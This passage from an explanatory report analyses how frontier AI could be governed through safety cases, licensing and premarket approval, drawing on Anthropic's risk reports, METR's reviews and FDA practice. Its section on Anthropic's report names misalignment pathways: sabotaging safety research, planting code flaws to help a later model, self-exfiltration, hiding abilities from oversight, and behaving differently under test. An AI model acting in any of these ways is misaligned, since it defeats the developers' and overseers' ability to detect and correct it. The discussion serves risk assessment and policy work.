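A company's safety framework applies to all of its frontier models, whereas a safety case covers one system in one setting. If Larkfield's framework set the 15-point limit, the safety case could cite it. Larkfield would still have to show that it followed the framework and explain why a model that stays within the framework's limits is safe.

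Whoever writes a safety case starts by assuming the system is unsafe and must argue that it is safe enough. This assumption guides the writer but creates no legal burden by itself, although it resembles affirmative safety. To create that burden, a legislature would have to specify that an unconvincing case counts against the developer.

### Who reads it, against what standard, and with what result

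A safety case can have different readers. In the process that Buhl and colleagues describe, the developer writes the case, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and a decision-maker such as a board or a regulator receives it. A regulator may both review the case and make the decision.

The safety case format does not set the standard either. A regulator may set the objectives or leave them to the developer. They may be numbers, as in Larkfield's case, or comparisons, as when makers of self-driving cars commit to making them at least as safe as a human driver. Some industries use bands. Above one limit the risk is unacceptable, below a lower limit it needs no further work, and in between the operator must take every reasonably practicable precaution. Someone also has to decide how confident the reviewer must be, for example whether it is enough to think it 60% likely that Larkfield's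 risk is under 1 in 10 million.

The consequences of failure come from outside the format as well. Nuclear regulators require an approved safety case before they license a plant, but it is the licensing law that creates this gate. Buhl and colleagues also describe several uses that need no legal gate:

- A company can use safety cases for its own decisions. One team writes the case, a separate team reviews it, and senior managers decide whether to start training or release the model. Developers can also update the case afterward as a way of managing risk.
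- A law can require developers to submit safety cases without giving the regulator any power to punish them or hold back a release. Officials would learn how the leading companies handle risk, which could help them write standards for less advanced systems.
- Where a law already obliges developers to manage risks, as in the European Union, a regulator can use safety cases to check whether they have done enough.
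- After an accident, a safety case can help show whether the developer was negligent when it deployed the model.

The document could matter a great deal to Larkfield in a negligence case, because it would record that the company knew about the second trial and how it explained the result away.

Safety cases also require the developer to work out which tests and safeguards are adequate and to defend its choice. Officials who write detailed rules have to know this themselves, and their knowledge can go out of date. Buhl and colleagues think safety cases suit frontier AI because the technology changes quickly, the companies know more than the regulators, and only a handful of developers are involved. They acknowledge that safety cases depend heavily on officials' judgment, are harder for outsiders to scrutinize and may leave more room for undue favors. They suggest combining the approaches,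 with fixed rules for well-understood risks and for systems no longer at the frontier.

They did not think the method was ready for heavy use in 2024. They argued that developers should start writing safety cases, because practice is how they will improve, but that decision-makers should not rely on the results until the methods are more robust.

### Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews

Anthropic has partly put this into practice. It published the 2025 pilot report by Bowman and colleagues to rehearse for obligations that its own safety policy might later impose. Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses the company's models as of July 15. The most capable model, which the report calls Model 2, was used only inside the company.

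The longest argument concerns misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developer did not intend. Anthropic's report lists eight pathways to catastrophe, including a model deliberately doing poor safety research, planting flaws in computer code to help a later model, and copying itself out of the company's control. Anthropic then distinguishes known misalignment from unknown kinds, which might appear in most situations or only in particular ones. For each type, it considers how likely the misalignment is, how much harm it would do, and how likely the company is to stop the harm.

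Eight main claims support the conclusion that the risk is low. Many of the later ones depend on the first, that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning abilities to undermine the company's oversight without leaving evidence. Anthropic has seen no severe hidden misalignment, which is good evidence that there is none if the models lack these abilities, but very weak evidence if they have them. The case is mostly about trustworthiness and control, but it depends on this inability argument. Anthropic lists that dependence among the report's limitations, along with the possibilities that models notice tests more often than the company believes and that dangerous abilities appear suddenly as models grow.

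According to ai.rud.is, the company rated this risk "very low" in its previous report and raised the rating to "low" in August. These ratings are much less exact than an objective such as 1 in 10 million per year, and a reviewer can more easily agree with them without being convinced.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's assessment in October. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

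METR therefore accepted the conclusion for a reason that will not last. If the risk is low because the model's capabilities are limited, the same safeguards would not justify the same conclusion for a stronger model.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication and redact any part of the text, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The review appeared two months after the report and did not decide whether Anthropic could release or keep using any model.

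In November METR reviewed a different part of the same report, this time with extensive non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold for this kind of risk. A conclusion can be true even if a claim supporting it is false, just as Larkfield's model might exceed the 15-point limit and still not cause an attack. Whether a developer in that position has met its obligations depends on whether the rule is about the threshold or the risk.

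### Looking for evidence of safety

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studies accidents, published an influential criticism of safety cases in 2011. She argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that confirms it and to read ambiguous evidence as support. She thought the analysis should try to show that the system is unsafe. Buhl and colleagues cite her among critics who warn that safety cases can give false assurance because good ones are hard to write and review. They add that there is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, although most practitioners believe they do.

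A small example from Anthropic's February 2026 report shows why the worry is reasonable. Anthropic had surveyed people about their use of its model as part of its argument that the model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found that the summary had counted one missing answer as a negative one, which presumably favored Anthropic's conclusion, though the error may have been careless. METR had larger complaints about the sample size, the framing of the questions and the coarseness of the possible answers, and it concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk.

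One reply to Leveson is that independent reviewers can correct the author's bias, and METR did catch the miscounted answer. Buhl and colleagues recommend that different parts of a company write, review and stress-test each case, and that outsiders take part. But a reviewer who sees only the author's evidence can more easily find mistakes in it than notice evidence the author never looked for. METR's review of the February report worked better partly because METR had evidence of its own. METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because its own evaluations supported it, as did the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

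Another reply is to assign someone to argue the opposite. Joshua Clymer, who co-wrote the 2024 affirmative safety proposal, suggested with other colleagues that year that regulators review safety cases alongside "risk cases", which argue that a system is too dangerous. An opposing team at Larkfield would probably begin with the second trial, then look for biologists whom the model had helped and for users who had got past the limits on its use. This answers Leveson more directly than review does, because the opposing team has a reason to search for evidence of danger.

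In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan of the University of York are skeptical of risk cases. They point out that the UK Ministry of Defence reviewed and rejected them, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. This history is a good reason for caution, but rejecting risk cases as a replacement does not show that they would be useless alongside a safety case. The harder problem arises if the two arguments seem equally strong, because only a burden of persuasion can then decide between them, and neither document supplies one.

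### Have frontier safety cases drifted from safety engineering?

The York paper, published in March 2026, makes a broader complaint. Advocates of safety cases for AI justify them largely by their record in aviation, nuclear power and similar industries. Feakins and colleagues argue that this record does not support safety cases for AI if researchers leave out the methods those industries use.

Feakins and colleagues' main example is timing. In established practice, engineers start the safety case when they begin designing a system and keep it up to date until the system is retired. Much of the work on AI safety cases concentrates on deployment, where the argument is that a finished model is safe because tests have found nothing dangerous in it. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout the design, not because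 test planes did not crash. Tests such as firing birds at the engine are only one part of the argument. For a frontier model, a fuller case would cover choices about the training data, the training methods and the model's basic design.

They find problems in the arguments too. In one published template for a cyberattack inability case, the claim that the system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is enough. They also object to a proposal to turn safety case arguments into fixed standards, since the format exists to let developers tailor their arguments to the system. And they question the focus on catastrophes, asking whether a wrong goal learned in training becomes a hazard only once it could cost billions of dollars. They think all this risks "paper safety", in which the document becomes a bureaucratic exercise that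 approves decisions the company has already made.

Some of this criticism is a matter of emphasis. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that Buhl and colleagues described the safety case as a document that developers should build up during training and revise after release. The criticism applies better to Larkfield's short case, which leaves out how the company trained the model and would look the same if the low trial scores were due to luck. It applies less to Anthropic's August report, which examines whether the company's training processes could have produced hidden misalignment and covers models used inside the company as well as the risks of outside use. But a report on finished models still comes after the main design decisions.

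Feakins and colleagues offer their own diagram, with the top-level claim that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The diagram covers two dangers: deceptive models, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The argument for each covers controls during development, at deployment and afterward. The evidence comes from published research on many systems, so the diagram shows how to arrange an argument but does not establish that any particular model is safe.

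## Licensing: permission to carry on an activity

A safety case covers one system in one setting, while a license usually outlasts any single product. Larkfield might release five models under one license, and if it broke the conditions while selling the second, it could lose the right to release the third.

### From application to withdrawal

Lawmakers first have to choose what needs permission. They can license a person such as an airline pilot, a firm such as a bank, a site such as a nuclear power station, an activity, or a piece of equipment. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) points out that in the United States even an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before its makers may test it. The choice affects which gaps remain. A license for Larkfield's data center would not cover computers the company rented elsewhere, and a license for its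 engineers would not stop its managers from cutting the security budget.

The applicant then has to meet the entry criteria, which may concern its finances, staff or premises, or the safety of what it makes. If the authority is satisfied, it grants the license with conditions. For AI developers, Anderljung and colleagues suggest conditions such as protecting models from theft, keeping registers of risks and safety incidents, and assessing the risks before each new training run. The authority needs inspectors to check that license holders meet the conditions. American laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens or toxins already have to register with the government, follow rules on handling them, carry out security risk assessments and submit to inspections.

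The Administrative Procedure Act, as published by the National Archives, normally requires a US federal agency to give a license holder written notice of the problem and a chance to correct it before ending the license. The agency can skip both steps if the holder broke the rules willfully, or if public health, interest or safety requires it. ATF, the federal agency that licenses explosives dealers, follows the same pattern, and its *Opportunity for compliance* gives the holder 15 days to respond. Fifteen days is a long time for an AI service with millions of users, so the safety exception would probably matter more than the normal procedure.

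If the holder of a license for a continuing activity applies for renewal in time, the existing license stays in force until the agency decides on the application.

A company that could lose its license has a strong reason to comply, because it cannot budget for losing its business the way it can for a fine. But officials may hesitate to shut down a service that hospitals and government offices use every day, and a company that expects them to hesitate has less to fear. Suspending one activity or adding a condition is a more believable threat. The Act's definition of licensing covers such smaller steps, including limiting, amending and modifying a license.

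Authorities can also exclude people from activities that need no license. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, can bar someone from serving as a director of a listed company, although directors need no license. If an authority does nothing, a newcomer may start work unless a licensing rule requires permission first.

### Licenses granted on other grounds

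A license need not involve any proof of safety. The U.S. Federal Communications Commission awards many licenses to use radio spectrum by auction. Two networks that transmit on the same frequency in the same place would interfere with each other, so the commission gives one company, usually the highest bidder, the right to use that frequency there. Technical rules limit how the winner may transmit, but a bidder does not win by showing that its network is safer than its rival's.

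An amateur radio license is closer to a safety license, because applicants must pass an exam that includes some questions about safe operation. But the exam tests only the applicant, and nobody examines the transmitter, which the applicant may have built at home.

An AI license could work either way. A government worried mainly about espionage might license every developer that keeps its model weights secure and employs vetted staff. Larkfield could meet both conditions while its two biology trials still contradicted each other. Its license would be useful evidence that the weights were hard to steal, but not evidence about whether the model helps people make biological weapons.

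### Why a lawyer may call a product approval a license

The Administrative Procedure Act's definition of a license, quoted earlier, includes an agency "approval" and an agency "certificate". If an agency wants to withdraw a company's approval, the company's lawyers have a practical reason to call that approval a license, because the Act's rules on notice and a chance to comply protect license holders.

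Licensing and premarket approval overlap, since an agency can attach conditions to either and can later withdraw it. But an approval covers a particular product, while a license covers an activity. A drug maker that loses its approval for one medicine can keep selling its others, whereas a bank that loses its license has to stop banking. A license also covers products the authority has never examined, so a bank can usually offer a new type of savings account without applying for a new license.

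### Licenses to develop and licenses to deploy

Anderljung and colleagues considered two stages at which a frontier developer might need a license. A deployment license, which they compared to the rules for medicines, would permit wide release. The developer would get and keep it by demonstrating compliance with a set of safety standards. A development license would be needed earlier, to build the model.

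They gave several reasons why a deployment license might not be enough. Thieves can steal a model before its release. Developers often use a new model internally and let paid testers try it, which blurs the line between development and deployment. And a company might never release its most dangerous model, instead using it to create inventions to sell. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows that this last concern was realistic. The company's most capable model was one it used only internally, so a deployment license would not have covered it.

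In a footnote, Anderljung and colleagues add that a government could license the activity or the entity at either stage. This gives four possible rules, which would have quite different effects on Larkfield.

| | Permission covers the company | Permission covers each act |
|---|---|---|
| **Development** | Larkfield may train any number of large models while it meets the conditions | Larkfield needs permission for each large training run |
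| **Deployment** | Larkfield may release any number of large models while it meets the conditions | Larkfield needs permission for each large model it releases |

The bottom-right rule is premarket approval under another name, and is the rule Anderljung and colleagues describe when they discuss deployment. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) proposes something like the top-right rule as one part of a longer approval process. Before training a model above a large computing threshold, a company would need a "Training Authorization", for which the regulator would verify security and safety measures agreed in advance. Neither rule in the left-hand column makes Larkfield wait once it has its license.

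Rules in the right-hand column let the regulator look more closely, but they take more time. They also require a definition of a new model, which is awkward when developers update their models every few weeks. Rules in the left-hand column avoid that problem, but they assume that a company's general competence is a good guide to its next model. This may be reasonable for security, which depends on the company's habits, but it is less reasonable for dangerous capabilities, which can appear unexpectedly in a well-run company's model.

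Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest activities, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other rules looked inadequate. They did not recommend it for the models of 2023. They also warned that a regulator without enough expertise would be easier for the industry to capture.

### The American proposals of 2023

Licensing had by then become a prominent idea in Washington. On April 19, 2023, Jason Matheny, the head of the research organization RAND, told a Senate panel that "we need a licensing regime", as MeriTalk reported. Anderljung and colleagues quote him as also wanting the government to be able to stop companies from freely sharing models above a certain size and capability, and to demand guarantees of security before deployment. These powers go well beyond a license, because the first would forbid some developers to publish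 their weights whether or not they had one, and the second would set a condition for deploying a model.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified before another Senate panel on May 16. According to the transcript, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, Senator Lindsey Graham pointed out that nobody can simply decide to build a nuclear power plant, and asked whether tools like Altman's should need a license. Altman said yes, and agreed that an agency should be able to take the license away. The AI critic Gary Marcus also supported an agency. Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred to build on existing regulators and conceded only that some tools might need a license.

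Altman told another senator that his proposed agency would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and enforce safety standards, according to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*. An "effort" could be a company, a training run or a finished model, so his answer fits every rule in the table. Commentary was ambiguous in the same way. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, quoted its director on the possible need to "license AI software" and in the next sentence discussed how to license firms.

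In September Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a more definite framework. Companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, would have to register with an independent oversight body. According to the summary from Blumenthal's office, a license would depend on maintaining programs for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and reporting harmful incidents. The body could audit companies seeking licenses, and its staff would face strict rules on conflicts of interest.

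Of the four ideas, the framework contains little besides licensing. A company would have to test its models before release, but no official would have to approve the results. The summary doesn't specify how safe a model must be, who loses if the tests are inconclusive, or whether the company must set out an argument that the model is safe. Larkfield could run its two biology trials, record the conflicting results, release the model and keep its license. An agency could write stricter conditions later, but licensing alone would not impose them.

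By May 2025 Altman was asking the Senate for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", as Fortune (2025) reported.

### Rules that apply only to large companies

A law that covers only the biggest AI companies singles out firms, as a licensing law does, but it need not require them to get permission to operate. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that a company's own characteristics should decide whether frontier rules apply to it. Its sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one.

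They take no position on what those companies should have to do. The options they list range from disclosing risky activities to the kind of oversight that nuclear plants receive, with operating licenses for each site and continuous inspection. Only the strictest options include a license. Under the mildest, a company that crossed the spending line would have to publish some information but could keep training models while it wrote the disclosure.

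A legislature could also do the reverse and require a license from anyone who trains a model above a computing threshold, however small the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that such thresholds have become outdated. California's SB 1047, vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That same month, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that almost certainly fell below that threshold yet outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics.

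Their case for regulating companies also helps explain why someone might want to license them. A medicine that has already shipped rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does later, while a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight. They think AI is more like banking. Larkfield's chat service could become dangerous without any change to the model if the company neglected its filters or hired a saboteur. A one-time decision about the model would miss this, but continuing duties on the company would not require a license. Regular reporting and inspection could do much of what a license would.

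### Does licensing protect the companies that already have a license?

Some experts disdained Altman's proposal and others applauded it, BigDATAwire (2023) reported. Critics of licensing commonly suspect that established companies like it because it keeps out newcomers. Anderljung and colleagues, who include employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, accept that regulation can strengthen incumbents and say that the people designing it should work against this.

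Part of the problem is that holding a license carries a fixed cost. Suppose the necessary staff, audits and security cost $30 million a year. That is 0.3% of spending for a company that spends $10 billion a year, 3% for one that spends $1 billion and 30% for one that spends $100 million. According to GeekWire, Altman's answer was to aim the rules at the few companies able to train the largest models, and Pirate Wires (2023) understood him to want smaller, open-source developers left out. Ball and Ramakrishnan use the same argument for a high spending threshold. If the threshold were $1 billion, the $100 million company in this example would pay nothing and the $1 billion company could probably afford the license.

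A threshold does less to solve the problem of delay. A challenger that has just grown large enough to need a license might have to wait six months for it. With a budget of $1 billion a year, it could spend up to $500 million in that time on people and computers it cannot fully use. An incumbent waiting six months for a renewal would lose nothing, because its old license would stay in force. A slow agency therefore hurts challengers far more than incumbents, even if every official is honest. Lawmakers could reduce the imbalance with provisional licenses or a deadline after which the applicant may go ahead unless the agency objects.

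This makes the objection serious, although the history does not show that OpenAI wanted licensing as a barrier. IBM, also an incumbent, argued against a new agency, and two years later OpenAI had stopped emphasizing licensing. The political climate had also changed by then, so OpenAI's retreat is weak evidence either way.

The objection applies much less to a burden of proof on its own. Every company would have to pay for evidence, and a newcomer with little testing experience might find it harder to produce, but it could enter the market immediately. A duty to write a safety case, on its own, would be milder still, because the main cost would be skilled staff time, which is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. Established companies might still gain some advantage if officials came to expect arguments like theirs.

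### Models from abroad and models anyone can download

Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* said in 2023 that Altman's plan "isn't ready for prime time". One difficulty is that a national license cannot stop people in other countries from training models. Graham raised this at the hearing, telling Altman that without doing something about China "you'll never quite get this right". Altman replied that some controls would need to apply globally, though not necessarily through a world organization.

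A government can require a deployment license from any company that sells AI services to its residents, including foreign companies, wherever they trained the model, just as a foreign bank needs permission to open a local branch. A model that anyone can download is much harder to control, because there may be no company providing a service. Anderljung and colleagues give the early example of LLaMA, a language model Meta announced in February 2023. Researchers could apply to use its weights, but within a week people had posted them on several websites, in breach of Meta's terms.

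Downloads also weaken the power that sets licensing apart, which is the power to stop an activity by revoking permission. If Larkfield loses its license, its chat service can close that day, but copies of any weights it had already published would go on working on other people's computers. A developer that has published its weights also cannot meet some license conditions, such as monitoring users for signs of misuse. A license with those conditions amounts to a ban on open release, and its supporters should defend it as a ban.

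Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that rules for the largest companies may not be adequate if highly dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and that they have no very good answer to this problem. Controls on possessing powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation, so they favor heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure. But they think rules for the leading companies would still be necessary, because the most advanced systems would have risks of their own. This reply works if the leaders are far enough ahead for their rules to give others time to prepare. If anyone can download an equally dangerous model a few months later, licensing the leaders brings only a short delay, although even that may help people repair software or prepare for an epidemic.

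The objection applies at least as strongly to a bare burden of proof. A court cannot make an anonymous uploader prove anything, and if Larkfield loses its case a year after publishing its weights, no judgment can undo the release. A development license at least lets an authority require good security before anyone can steal the weights. A bare safety case cannot reach everyone either, since a developer outside the country can decline to write one. People who reject licensing because it cannot reach foreign or open models therefore have reason to doubt all four ideas.

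### Licensing and the First Amendment

American courts are suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that make people get permission before they speak. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, examine whether licensing AI models would be a prior restraint. They use "licensing" to mean permission for individual models, covering training, the release of weights and access through an online service, so their analysis applies most directly to the right-hand column of the table above.

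Whether the US government can require a license for an AI model depends partly on whether the model is speech. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged a federal rule that required a license to export Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. A district court agreed that his software was speech. Mark and Scher read the later appeal ruling as denying speech protection to object code, the machine-readable version of a program. They conclude that courts would probably protect training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss as text, but not model weights, which people cannot read. The Bernstein rulings do not bind other courts, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech.

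Even if courts treated the release of a model as speech, Mark and Scher think a licensing scheme could survive if it had clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a court, and if the government bore the burden of justifying a refusal. A scheme would not need these safeguards if it regulated only the time, place and manner of speech, regardless of content. Tests for dangerous biology might fail that condition, because they assess what a model writes. The government would then have to show that its rule was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Mark and Scher are encouraged by a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups without requiring proof that an attack was imminent.

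The fourth safeguard creates a difficulty for affirmative safety. Mark and Scher describe approval as a system in which companies "must demonstrate safety", and say it would require developers to make a safety case before development begins. Approval would then include both a burden of proof and a safety case. Their constitutional argument needs neither, since an agency could review a plain table of test results, and the burden of proof may weaken it. If Larkfield applied with two conflicting trials, an agency that follows affirmative safety would refuse. The agency would then have to justify the refusal in court, where "the evidence is inconclusive" might not be enough.

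A legislature could try to avoid this by requiring the applicant to show that it meets the standard, for example that a model raises novices' success by less than 15 percentage points. The agency would then justify its refusal by pointing out that Larkfield had not shown this. It is unclear whether a court would accept that justification or see it as shifting the government's burden to the speaker. The problem would not arise in the same form if companies did not need permission before release. Neither a burden of proof that applies only after release nor a duty to write a safety case restrains a release in advance, although a company might object on other First Amendment grounds to being punished for a release or compelled to write the document.

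## Premarket approval: a decision before release

Lawmakers who want to require approval before a developer releases a model have to settle what triggers review, what the applicant must submit and show, who decides and how quickly, what happens if the agency doesn't respond, who has to justify a refusal, and which later changes require another review. How an American court would treat the rule depends partly on how quickly the agency must decide and who has to justify a refusal.

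Gates can differ on nearly all of these points. For example, the FDA runs two gates for medical devices.

### Two gates for medical devices

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Makers can sell most devices in the lowest class, such as tongue depressors, without any review. Most devices in the middle class, such as powered wheelchairs, need 510(k) clearance. Devices in the highest class, such as replacement heart valves, generally need what the FDA calls premarket approval. Both routes are premarket approval in the broad sense, because the maker may not sell the device until the FDA authorizes it.

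| | Full premarket approval | 510(k) clearance |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | A high-risk device | A medium-risk device similar to one already sold |
| What the maker submits | Clinical trials, laboratory tests, manufacturing details, labeling | A comparison with the existing device, usually with laboratory tests |
| What the maker must show | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness | Substantial equivalence to the existing device |
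| Clock in the statute | The FDA has 180 days to decide | The maker must notify the FDA at least 90 days before selling |
| If the FDA stays silent | No sale | No sale |
| Standard fee | $636,732 | $28,653 |

The fees in the FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)* apply from October 2026 to September 2027. Small businesses pay a quarter of the standard fee. A maker whose device has low or moderate risk but is unlike anything on the market can use the De Novo route, which costs $191,020.

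"Reasonable assurance" involves weighing benefits against risks, so a dangerous heart valve can pass if patients would die without it. Under the thresholds that Wasil and colleagues proposed for AI, a regulator could consider benefits when it chose a threshold, but Larkfield could not make up for failing to meet the threshold by showing that its model was unusually useful.

For 510(k) clearance, the maker must show that its device has the same intended use as an existing device and is as safe and effective. If the technology differs, the difference must not raise new kinds of safety questions. As with full approval, the maker fails if the evidence is inconclusive, but the claim it has to prove is much easier.

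A similar rule for AI would let Larkfield release its model by showing that it was no more dangerous than one already on sale. This would be attractive because Larkfield could run both models through the same trial and would not have to estimate the chance of a biological attack. But if each new model could be 10% riskier than the last without anyone detecting it, the tenth successor could be about 2.6 times as risky as the original. If the original was already too dangerous, any comparison with it would be misleading evidence of safety.

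Neither route requires a safety case. FDA guidance from 2014 recommends one for infusion pumps, but makers normally submit test results, descriptions and labeling in the FDA's format, without an overall argument.

### Who decides, and how long it takes

FDA staff decide on both routes. For some high-risk devices they first consult a panel of outside experts, whose advice does not bind them. The FDA (2026) also accredits outside organizations to do the main review of some 510(k) submissions, but it makes the final decision. In other systems the company decides. Ziosi and colleagues point to a European Union framework that requires AI developers to explain in a model report why they are going ahead with deployment. The developer does not have to wait for anyone else's decision.

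The FDA has agreed with industry to decide 90% of full-approval applications within 180 days, or 320 days if it consults a panel, and 95% of 510(k) submissions within 90 days. These goals exclude the time companies take to answer the FDA's questions.

According to the FDA's *Agenda for Quarterly Meeting on MDUFA V (FY 2023-2027) Performance* (2026), applications for full approval from fiscal year 2024 that did not go to a panel took an average of 320 days to reach a decision. The FDA had the file for 171 of those days and the company for the other 149. The average for fiscal 2025 was 240 days as of the end of June 2026, but 13 of the 86 applications were still awaiting a decision and will probably raise it.

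FDA reviewers usually take nearly all the time they have. About four in five decisions on the 2025 applications came on the agency's 176th day or later, and 71 of the 73 met the 180-day goal. An AI regulator given 180 days would probably take about that long too, even for easy cases.

The same FDA figures show that 510(k) submissions move faster. At three of the eight device offices, which cover heart devices, dental devices and several other fields, submissions from fiscal 2025 took an average of 154 to 160 days. The companies accounted for about half of that time.

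These averages measure the time to a decision, which may not be an approval. Of the 69 applications for full approval from fiscal 2023 that did not go to a panel, 14 received a "not approvable" decision, after which a company can try to fix the problems. MedTech Dive (2026) reported an analyst's estimate that devices approved in the first half of 2026 had taken nearly 599 days on average, up from about 402 the year before. The 2026 average covers only 23 devices, and a few very slow cases raised it.

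### What later changes reopen

Most of the FDA's approvals for high-risk devices are for changes to products it has already approved. Emergo by UL, a consultancy, counted roughly 41 original approvals and 2,210 approvals of changes in the FDA's records for 2025.

The FDA's requirements for changing an approved device depend on the type of change. A major new use needs new clinical data and a fee of $509,386, nearly as much as a new application. A significant design change usually goes through a 180-day review for $95,510, and a small one may need only a meeting and a fee of $44,571. For many manufacturing changes, the maker sends a notice, pays $10,188, and may go ahead after 30 days unless the FDA objects. A new device such as a heart valve, by contrast, cannot be sold until the FDA approves it.

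In 2022 Congress also allowed device makers to ask the FDA to approve a plan for future changes along with the device. Once the plan is approved, the maker can make those changes without a new application. This suits software, which changes often, and it is probably the most useful part of device law for anyone designing premarket approval for AI.

### A gate where the government has to win in court

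American merger law also makes companies wait, but it puts the burden of persuasion on the government. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a deal above a certain size must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department and then wait, usually for 30 days. If officials demand more documents and data, the companies must supply them and then usually wait another 30 days. If neither agency acts by then, the companies may complete the deal.

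To block a deal, the two agencies have to go to court and persuade a judge that it may substantially lessen competition. Government lawyers often begin by showing that the merged company would have a very large share of the market, which creates a presumption against the deal. The companies then have to produce a great deal of evidence in reply, but the burden of persuasion stays with the government, so the companies win if the judge finds the evidence evenly balanced.

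An agency that does not object to a deal can still challenge it later. The FTC let Facebook buy Instagram in 2012, sued over the purchase in 2020 and lost at trial in 2025. A similar rule applied to makers of new chemicals until Congress changed the law in 2016. They had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency 90 days before production and could go ahead unless it acted to stop them.

*Certified Safe* recounts that the 1938 drug law gave the FDA only 60 days to reject an unsafe drug, after which the company could sell it. In 1960 the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey received an application for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. She kept it off the American market by repeatedly telling the company that its application was incomplete, which prevented the 60 days from running out. The drug turned out to cause severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress required the FDA's positive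 approval, so a drug could no longer reach the market just because the FDA hadn't rejected it in time.

A merger-style gate for AI would give officials 30 days to review Larkfield's two trials. They could demand the underlying data, negotiate conditions or warn hospitals and laboratories. But if they went to court with only two conflicting trials, they would probably lose. The gate would still be stronger than the 2026 executive order's access window of up to 30 days, which is voluntary.

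### How well drug-style approval fits frontier AI

Carpenter and Ezell (2024) ask in *An FDA for AI?* whether approval regulation, which requires testing and official permission as for new drugs, would suit frontier AI. They argue that the testing and the regulator's veto strengthen each other. A firm will usually accept weaker evidence than the regulator will, so the veto makes it test more. Because the regulator needs the test results to decide, it can also set rules for how the firm runs the tests. Drug companies earn most of their profit from new products, so even a successful company wants the regulator to trust it the next time it seeks approval.

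Premarket approval works for drugs because of several conditions that Carpenter and Ezell think frontier AI meets poorly. One is that the product is clearly defined. A drug is a particular molecule, and every patient in a trial takes the same one. An AI model changes when its developer or its users train it further or connect it to new software. It is hard to say when the result counts as a new model, or whether an accident involving one version is evidence about another.

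Drug regulators also usually know which companies to watch. The leading AI developers are well known too, but Carpenter and Ezell note that cheaper training could bring in many smaller organizations with little capacity for paperwork. Companies that build AI products on someone else's model pose a separate difficulty, because they make choices that affect safety but often lack the expertise and inside information to test the model properly.

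Deep uncertainty about harm is probably the most serious problem with premarket approval of AI models. Doctors have studied liver damage from drugs for decades and know how to detect it and how patients fare afterward. Trials with thousands of patients can then estimate how often it happens. If none of 3,000 patients suffers a particular harm, statisticians can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000. Showing a rate below 1 in 100,000 the same way would take 300,000 patients, and nobody can run that many independent trials of whether an AI model causes a catastrophe.

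People may be able to name a harm from AI without being able to estimate its probability, and some harms may not have occurred to anyone. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, to bank stress tests. Supervisors ran stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, but they did not imagine a severe enough fall in house prices. Unlike a drug, a model may also behave better during tests than in use.

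Even when the right tests exist, someone has to check that companies run them. Carpenter and Ezell cite research on drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had completed 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and AI developers face nothing similar. Evaluations by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation let officials see more than they did in 2024, but developers take part voluntarily.

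A developer might also avoid premarket approval by hiding a new model or building it abroad. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that data center operators could help officials detect it. Harm from a model can spread across borders, whereas a dangerous drug mostly harms the people who take it, so Carpenter and Ezell think common international rules matter far more for AI than for medicine.

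Finally, developing an AI model carries risks even if the model is never released. Unlike a failed drug, which is unlikely to hurt anyone if it is never sold, an unreleased model can still be stolen, so approval required only before release may come too late.

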